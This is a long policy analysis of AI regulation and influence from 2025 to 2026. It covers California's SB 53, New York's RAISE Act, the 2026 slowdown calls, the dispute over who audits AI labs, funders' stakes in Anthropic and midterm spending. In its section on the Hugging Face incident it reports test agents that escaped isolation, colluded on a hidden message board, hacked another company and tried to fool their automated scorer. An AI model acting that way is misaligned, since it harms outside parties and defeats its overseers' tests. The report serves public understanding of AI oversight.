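### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's working group published a draft report in March 2025, invited comments, and published the final version in June. The group recommended more transparency, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting incidents, but did not endorse any particular bill. The final version noted that the evidence of some severe risks had grown since the draft. Wiener then rewrote SB 53, originally a bill on whistleblowers and public computing, to include much of what the group had recommended. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, but the Center for AI Safety's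 advocacy arm did not.

SB 53 requires considerably less than SB 1047 would have. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. They may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic risk, which the law defines by casualties and damage. The law has no shutdown requirement. The July version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

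New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only after legislators accepted amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the text closer to California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an oversight office in its financial regulator. A pro-AI political fund targeted Assembly member Alex Bores, who co-wrote the act. The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. A federal law could still override both states' acts, and the draft Great American AI Act would partly do so.

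### Where elected officials could overrule the experts

SB 1047's sponsors held no official position and relied on private money, but elected officials had more chances to stop them than to stop any of the other experts. Legislators in both chambers could publicly amend any line of the bill, and the governor could veto it. SB 53 preserves that control by requiring a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year while leaving the legislature to decide whether to make them. SB 1047 would have given an appointed board a larger role in changing the law's scope.

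Britain's experts answer to elected ministers, who fund the institute and have changed its remit. Parliament can question the ministers, but it has never had a bill to amend. This oversight is adequate for a body that only tests models, but it would be much less adequate if companies had to obey the institute's decisions.

The chairs of the EU's Code were the furthest from elected control. Parliament had voted for the Act, but appointed experts, officials and the companies themselves argued over which of its risks companies must always assess. MEPs could only write letters. They seem to have regained some of what they had lost that way, but companies could apply more pressure because the Commission wanted them to sign the Code and they could refuse. If the Act had required a vote on the list of compulsory risks, experts could still have written the technical parts, but Google and Microsoft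 would have had to make their case on discrimination to elected politicians.

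## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the fight over who audits it

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI models had hacked another company during a test. Several heads of the largest AI companies then called for slower AI development, and the Trump administration blamed effective altruists for the alarm. Ten weeks after the disclosure, the heads of those companies signed an agreement with President Trump that promised outside audits of their safety controls. Many of the people involved have ties to the donor-funded network, so critics have treated the episode as their best example yet of regulatory capture. The episode also started an argument over whether consulting firms would make better auditors than donor-funded researchers.

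### From the hack to the call for a slowdown

On 16 July, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the agents as its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, without the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. Anthropic made a similar admission about its own models around the same time, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

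On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI research done by AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Encode had co-sponsored the California bills SB 1047 and SB 53.

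The signatories included Dario Amodei, Dean Ball and OpenAI's chief scientist. Ball, a critic of the idea of a central AI regulator, had since joined OpenAI. The signatories didn't all want the same thing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one OpenAI researcher who did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

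The first outside investigation of the hack, by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, came out on 26 August. METR, a model-testing group, had advised Britain's taskforce under the name ARC Evals. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

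The investigators also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said the models were after the test's solutions. Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had worked out the answers by other means, but wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they got them.

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused the companies of racing towards an AI that could improve itself, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any company shares would have vested. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with his warning, according to Axios'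 *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Four days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* gives his two main reasons as AI's ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details needed work. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that all this took nine hours.

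### The Stanford Review's case for coordination

In October The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, described these events as a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Some of its evidence documents who paid or organised whom, and the rest relies on people's acquaintances and careers.

| Event | Documented funding or organising | Inferred from association or timing |
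|---|---|---|
| Letter of 28 July | Encode and Guidelight supported it; the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute support Encode | A Guidelight leader had a forum account and once worked at Longview |
| Report of 26 August | Coefficient Giving is among Redwood's largest donors | The investigators had worked at organisations with the same donors |
| Coxon's resignation | *The Wall Street Journal* ran an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's own post; Encode's general counsel shared the post within 15 minutes | Effective altruists planned the publicity |
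| Amodei's essay | Three rival executives endorsed it within hours | The earlier events had prepared the way for it |

The first row is the strongest. Two nonprofits helped to organise the letter, and major AI-risk donors fund at least one of them. Employees of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to effective altruism, made up about half the signatories in an early count that Mowshowitz reproduced. Almost 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with about 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google. But organisers can't make more than a thousand well-paid employees sign a letter, and no one, including the Review, has identified a grant for it.

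Some of the associations are weak. The Review mentions that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but the Guidelight leader worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after the fund had collapsed. A past employer is better evidence of association than a forum account, since people often keep the views and friends they acquire at work, but it does not show that the employer still directs them.

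Several of the newspaper's facts are also wrong or incomplete:

- It dates both companies' disclosures to 21 July, although Hugging Face had published its own on 16 July.
- It has over 1,200 agents colluding to escape, whereas METR counted about 1,200 on the message board, of which some 700 took part in the attack.
- It describes the July letter as a call to slow down, when the letter asked for the means to do so later.
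- It names Jaan Tallinn as the founder and leader of the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn founded with Max Tegmark and others.

The Review treats the August report as a step in the campaign, and its most serious omission is OpenAI's role in that report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI itself asked METR and Redwood to investigate. OpenAI had announced their involvement on 29 July. It also chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. OpenAI's control over these terms counts against the idea that effective altruists staged the investigation.

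Coxon's publicity does look planned. A newspaper interview appeared minutes before the resignation post, which takes preparation, and Coxon's X account was less than a week old. But anyone who wants a resignation to attract attention might call a reporter first. Encode's lawyer may have known in advance, or may just have been quick. Messages between Coxon and the network's organisers could settle this, but the Review does not cite any.

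### A real incident and people who were ready for it

The simpler explanation is that OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and this frightened people who build such agents. No donor arranged the attack, and the victim was the first company to report it. By 29 July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, Altman was discussing the need to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because the models of the time could not act coherently on their own. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he now considered the situation "totally different".

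The hack cannot fully explain these calls, because some came before it. In early June, Anthropic suggested slowing or suspending development, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026). The July letter does not mention Hugging Face, and its organisers had probably started work before the hack, since they could hardly have recruited so many employees of rival companies in a single week. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had also included independent audits in their draft bill in June.

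Both explanations are therefore partly right. The network had people, arguments and proposals ready, and the hack gave others a reason to listen. Haas found the same pattern in other fields. Preparing for an expected event is ordinary advocacy, as practiced by insurers and environmental groups. The network's preparation would count as capture only if the resulting policy served the network's interests at the public's expense.

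The network probably influenced the proposed remedy more than the alarm. Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and named METR as an example. METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It announced the money in August, before Amodei's essay, so the essay was not the reason for the funding. But outside evaluators clearly benefit when outside testing grows, even if they make no profit.

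OpenAI and Anthropic had interests of their own, as both were preparing to sell shares to the public. If all the leading developers slow down together, none of them loses ground to the others, and each can spend less on competing. The Business Times noted that competition authorities might not allow this. An agreement among market leaders to hold back their products would resemble Stigler's cartels more closely than anything in SB 53. But a slowdown would also delay the sales on which the companies' valuations depend, and Amodei wanted governments and outside evaluators to take part.

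### The campaign against effective altruism

The administration began responding within two days of Amodei's essay. On 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that fears of AI taking over were a hoax. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, described a wider effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

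A memo attacking effective altruists then circulated inside the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy and reported in *Scoop* that a political adviser to Trump who did not work for the White House had written it. An AFP report in Khaleej Times later called it a "White House memo", which overstates its official standing. The adviser accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser also named Amodei as a founder of the network. Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, and Anthropic has been distancing itself from the movement.

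Carpenter and Moss define capture as the work of a regulated industry, but they note that activists who value safety more than the public does might also capture a rule, so it is fair to examine the movement's values. Most of the values in the memo, though, have nothing to do with AI rules. A person's views on shrimp do not affect whether a test can detect an AI agent that is deceiving its operators. The memo's complaint about future people comes closest to the merits, since it matters if someone supports a strict rule mainly for their sake. But the executives who called for a slowdown were talking about attacks within months. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in six to 12 months.

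Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety, since global health had received much more of its money for many years. This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists care only about AI, but not to the worry about concentration, because a small share of a large movement's money can still pay for most of the outside experts in one field.

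### The agreement of 29 September

Trump changed course two weeks later. After a lunch at the White House, Trump signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four steps. Each company would:

1. set up controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
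2. give an internal team the power to check those controls;
3. work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess them;
4. have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and make sure someone fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that breaks it faces embarrassment but no fine. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump also planned to name about ten people to watch over the arrangement. The text left open making the steps law later. California's legislators had removed compulsory audits from SB 53 a year earlier, so the companies were now volunteering for audits that the state had decided not to require.

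The donor-funded network had promoted outside testing for years, but Trump's officials had distrusted the likely testers because of their beliefs. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the testers' ties to effective altruism had nearly made the idea unacceptable to Trump. He eventually accepted the audits, and allies of the administration turned to who should carry them out.

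On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Its members include David Sacks and Emil Michael, both opponents of a slowdown, according to World Journal's *川普盟友將提出AI危險警告的倡議聲音 變得邊緣化*, a Chinese-language summary of a *Washington Post* report. An elected president chose them and can dismiss them, so they are more accountable to voters than any foundation's grantees, but they are no more likely to hear both sides. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and a body that includes several prominent opponents of a slowdown may reach its conclusions as predictably as one full of people close to METR.

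### METR, Accenture and the meaning of independence

Sacks wrote on X in September that METR was too close to Anthropic to count as independent. After the accord, he argued on the *All-In* podcast that professional auditors rather than nongovernmental organisations should oversee AI. Other allies of Trump in the technology industry wanted the largest American consulting firms to do the work.

Part of this criticism is sound, and some people with no sympathy for Sacks share it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from auditing Anthropic under the rules for accountants. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could end METR's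 access at any time.

One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Conflict-of-interest rules would normally cover such a tie. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) includes METR's reply that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended and that METR takes no money from frontier AI companies. People who work in the field add that the field has always been small and that former company researchers are good at testing models. All of this may be true, but it would still be better for METR to keep relatives of company directors off such investigations.

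METR's report on the hack contains better evidence of pressure than any family tie. METR refused payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for experiments. In an unusually candid footnote, the investigators wrote that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and said this had affected "judgment calls" during editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. The pressure they describe comes from the company, so critics who fear only the influence of effective altruist donors overlook it.

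Shortly after Sacks's post, Anthropic announced that employees of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic and test its safeguards. Given the timing, Anthropic may have wanted an evaluator the administration would accept, though it was also looking for several evaluators at once. Anthropic said it is paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that in the long run the money should come from a common pool or from government. METR and other nonprofits were discussing similar work at Anthropic using their own funds.

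Accenture takes money from the companies it checks, while METR, a nonprofit, does not. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asked what happens to an auditor that publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" If Accenture found a serious fault a week before a model's planned release and insisted on a delay, it would risk its fee. METR would risk its access in the same situation, but not its income. Its donors might even welcome the alarm, which gives METR a reason to err towards overstating the risk.

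Large auditing firms have the advantages of more staff, written rules on conflicts of interest and a reputation in other industries to protect. But a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established standards, and AI has no equivalent standards. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model would behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, called testing more complex AI systems "a mess."

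Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Hiring a bigger firm to run them would not help if he is right, and if the tests are sound, the people who developed them are among the few who can run them. Brad Carson, a co-founder of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thought the dispute had little to do with expertise. He accused Trump's allies of trying to smear anyone who wanted meaningful regulation, and said the public was on the advocates' side.

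### Changing the auditors or changing who controls them

Replacing METR with Accenture would give donors less say over which dangers an auditor looks for and give the audited company more, because the company would choose and pay the firm. Voters would have no more control over Accenture than over METR. The change might be an improvement if the main danger is rules stricter than the public wants, but it would make things worse if the main danger is corrosive capture by companies.

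Who controls an auditor's access probably matters more than what kind of organisation the auditor is. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI rejected their account. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an auditor less, whether it is a charity or a consulting firm.

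On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Sacks's objections had not kept METR out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choices but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. Because OpenAI negotiated its own audit, it could decide which of its promises the audit had to meet, and it presented the arrangement as fulfilling the White House accord, in which it had never promised that much access.

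A law could take some of these decisions away from the companies. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have the government license independent verification organisations to test whether AI developers meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. California has already enacted two related laws, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a public register of AI auditors.

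Outsiders helped write these rules too. Fathom says it helped draft the FRONTIER Act, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, met one of the sponsors to support the provision on verifiers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the California laws. But legislators can amend a bill in public, and they can require a licensed auditor to disclose its funders, rotate its staff and report serious findings to the government as well as to the company's board, none of which the accord requires.

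By early December no federal law had replaced the voluntary arrangement, and the companies were still choosing their own auditors. In a second essay, Amodei had proposed audits and embedded evaluators and set out five elements as a minimum for legislation, according to Mowshowitz in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also opposed any broad federal override of state laws.

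## Funders' ties to AI companies and the rules on disclosure

Some donors who fund work on AI's dangers also own shares in Anthropic, so they have a financial stake in how AI is regulated. Anthropic's staff have promised to give away shares worth tens of billions of dollars, and much of that money will probably go to institutes that do similar work. These ties make it harder to treat the donor-funded network as an outside check on the industry, and they have mattered more since Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026.

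### From a grant to OpenAI to shares in Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. The seat gave Open Philanthropy a say in running an AI developer, though the funder could not profit from the grant. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI when the grant was made, was once Karnofsky's roommate, and Karnofsky is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, according to The Standard.

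Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others. Jaan Tallinn led its first major funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested, as Townhall's *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026) recounts. Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, later invested $500 million. Three of the best-known funders of work on AI risk therefore helped finance a company that now builds frontier models.

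Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, according to Forbes. Forbes valued the stake at $500 million that November and later put it at no more than 0.8% of the company. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass accused Anthropic of using alarm about AI to raise the value of these shares, which he said helped pay for the company's own safety evaluators. Protos covered the accusation in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz has said, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself.

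Even if both statements are true, there could still be a conflict of interest. In late November the stock market valued Anthropic at a little over $1 trillion, so a 0.8% stake would be worth about $8 billion. If a new law cut the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $800 million, nearly as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI this year. Moskovitz would be no poorer, but the foundation would have less to give away, which presumably matters to someone who has devoted a fortune to philanthropy.

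People have also moved between the funders and Anthropic. Karnofsky now works at the company, where he led the 2026 rewrite of its own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, was a founding member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors to the company's board. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group on frontier models, joined the trust later. Richard Fontaine, who heads the Center for a New American Security, is also a trustee. Chalfant presented an argument by Vivek Chilukuri, who works at that think tank, that government needs the industry's help. Chalfant named the think tank but did not mention Fontaine's role at Anthropic.

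Anthropic says the trustees hold no shares and are paid only for their time, so they gain nothing when the company's value rises. They illustrate the social closeness that Kwak described better than they illustrate a financial interest. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company prepared for investors, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

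Anthropic has also hired two former Biden administration officials, Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, for its policy staff (Wilcox, 2026, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*). Kelly was the first director of the US AI Safety Institute.

### The money Anthropic's staff have promised

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the pledge was worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February valuation, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. By the stock market listing, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

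About half of the company's employees also pledge shares through a matching scheme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that staff have pledged $23 billion and that the company may add $53 billion. The rest of the $156 billion is a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares.

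Much of this money may never arrive. The founders can withdraw their pledges, and the shares had fallen below their listing price by 24 November, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. But TechCrunch's interviews suggest that the money will mainly go to groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety research. If just 1% of the $156 billion went to AI safety and policy, they would receive about $1.6 billion, probably more than Coefficient Giving will commit to AI this year.

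The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company owned by Anthropic. Unlike a foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns, as The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026) that Anthropic could take the money back. The company says the fund will report on its activities and will not pay for lobbying or political giving, but those commitments would not stop it from paying for research that lobbyists cite.

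The biggest problem may be with nonprofits that want to review Anthropic's work. The company's safety rules recommend outside reviewers with no financial interest in it, but Karnofsky himself has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer hoping for such donations would have a reason to stay friendly with the employees whose work it was judging, even if it refused all money from the company.

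One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected donors in the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder might also refuse because it thinks protests don't work, so the refusal alone does not prove her claim about the motive. Transformer, which reported both complaints, disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder.

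### Whether effective altruists can still restrain the industry

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the online magazine AI Frontiers published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026). Williams argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Williams thinks effective altruists are in no position to hold the industry back, whereas David Sacks fears that they will.

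Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety received most of its 2023 funding from Open Philanthropy, has made the same complaint as the network's opponents. In an essay in the same magazine, he warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy AIs.

Anthropic has close ties to the effective altruism movement. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's AI laboratory combined. It is harder to show that these ties have stopped the movement's donors from opposing the company. Hendrycks's group sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic was resisting parts of it. Tallinn led the investment in Anthropic in 2021, but his Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023 and organised a statement calling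 for a ban on superintelligence in 2025.

Effective altruists have answered such criticism in general terms. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, told AFP in a report carried by Khaleej Times that the movement rests on shared values that people can interpret differently. On this view, some members' ties to AI companies do not commit the rest. This reply is reasonable where groups have different donors, but it will become less convincing if many come to depend on one company's shares.

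Jeff Kaufman, who directs a biosecurity project, responded to the comparison with FTX by pointing out that grantees had to return some of Bankman-Fried's money because it came from fraud. They would not have to return gifts of shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the AI industry collapsed. He is right about gifts already made, but a charity that has hired staff in expectation of next year's gifts depends on Anthropic's share price, which a law that slowed AI development would probably lower. Williams's charge therefore seems more worrying for the institutes that will depend on the new money than for donors such as Tallinn, whose record is already long enough to judge.

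### Election money in 2026

AI money also went into the midterm elections, mostly through two groups. The figures below come from *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report that NDTV Profit published within days of the vote, and *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, a Scripps News report based on federal election records.

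| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Main backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
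| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races then undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was in June, when Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a congressional primary. The group spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in November. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

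Winning candidates do not always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. But the group mostly needs to stop bills, which is easier than passing them. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, noted after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

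Both groups work through several related committees. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission. Its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, wants federal law to override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. On the other side, Public First provides most of the Jobs and Democracy PAC's money, according to The Stanford Review. A separate group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates, both of whom lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Anthropic also has a conventional company PAC, AnthroPAC, formed in April. Employees fund it through voluntary contributions, which federal law caps at $5,000 a year each, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied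 Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the central nonprofit on its side, $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift can be used to influence an election. But if Public First Action had already planned to spend $20 million of other donors' money on public education, one of Anthropic's gifts could cover that cost and free the other donors' money for campaigns. Only the group's detailed accounts would show whether anything like this happened.

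In elections, the distinction between donors and companies has largely disappeared. An AI company and people who fear AI catastrophes funded the same organisation, which by its own figures spent more than Leading the Future, the group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI employees also had some influence, as Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after many of them objected to the campaign against Bores.

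### What a financial stake would predict

If owning shares in Anthropic determined people's views on policy, shareholders should oppose rules that slow Anthropic down more than its rivals. They might accept a slowdown that applied to everyone. They should most strongly support rules that mainly hurt competitors, such as controls on chip sales to Chinese companies or limits on open models.

Anthropic's positions partly fit this prediction. It wants tighter chip controls and action against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Wilcox regards the chip controls and the company's warnings about open models as attempts to rig the rules. In its filing for investors, Anthropic said it would not slow down alone and would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger. One would expect all of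 this from people who own shares in the company, although someone who sincerely believed that slowing down alone was pointless might take the same position.

Other positions are hard to explain as self-interest. In July Anthropic said governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine them, and slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's own models would be among the first that governments could block. When it made its first gift to Public First Action, the company denied that its policies were for its own benefit, arguing that they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. The power to block models would do so, but the chip controls would not.

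Among the donors, Tallinn's record contradicts the prediction most clearly, since a pause would have cut the value of his investment. Coefficient Giving's record is harder to interpret. It has supported groups that wanted stricter laws than Anthropic did, but Elmore's complaint is consistent with the funder avoiding anything that would badly hurt the company. A researcher could compare its grants to advocates of a pause before and after Moskovitz's 2021 investment. If those grants largely stopped while its other AI grants grew, that would be some evidence that the investment influenced its funding.

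The prediction fits Leading the Future best. Its main backers run or invest in AI companies, and it campaigns for light regulation. They may sincerely believe that this is good for the country, but their positions match their interests more closely than the safety donors' positions do.

### Disclosure, recusal and public money

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* recommends more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent sources of funding, stronger transparency and ethics rules, better access for civil society groups, and procedural safeguards. Wei and colleagues designed these remedies to limit companies' influence, and two of them work less well against donors' influence. Foundations are an obvious source of funding independent of industry, but some own shares in AI companies. Donor-funded groups would also be among the first to use better access for civil society.

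The table sets the main remedies against problems that reporters and researchers have documented.

| Problem | Disclosure | Federal advisory committee rules | Recusal | Public funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-paid fellows in Congress | Yes | No | Only if it covers funders' interests | Yes |
| RAND's drafts for the White House | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| A foundation's shares in an AI company | Yes, if filings name the company | No | Only if it covers funders' interests | No |
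| Academic advisers' business interests | Yes | On federal committees | For government advisers | No |
| A few grantmakers deciding who becomes an expert | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Election spending by AI groups | Partly | No | No | No |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would reveal most of the problems, but only if it traces funding far enough back. If a senator's office reported that Horizon pays a fellow's salary, a reader would also need to know that Good Ventures is Horizon's largest identified donor and that Good Ventures' founders put Anthropic shares into a foundation. Protos found that the Good Ventures Foundation's latest available tax filing named hundreds of public stocks but grouped private investments into general categories, so readers could not tell whether the foundation held Anthropic shares. Future filings may be clearer, since Anthropic is now a public company.

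Each fellow or institute could use a standard form to disclose its largest original funders, the share of its income they provide, and any stake they hold in a company that the proposed rule would affect. With such a form, California's legislators would have known about Hendrycks's business interest before their first vote on SB 1047. The form would also have shown the company ties that Casper and colleagues found among academics who called for evidence-based policy. Disclosure is harder to get from election groups, because nonprofits like Public First Action generally don't have to name their donors in public, although Anthropic announced its gifts voluntarily.

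The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when the president or an agency sets up or uses a group for collective advice and the group includes people from outside the federal government. The group must have a charter, announce its meetings, hold most of them in public and keep records that people can inspect. Its members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. The act would probably cover the ten or so people Trump planned to appoint to watch over the September accord, if they included outsiders and advised the president as a group. It does not cover Congress, so it does not apply to fellows there. It also does not cover RAND's help with Biden's executive order, because a think tank offering its own advice is not a committee. A similar rule in Brussels would have covered the company workshops on the EU's code, whose minutes are missing.

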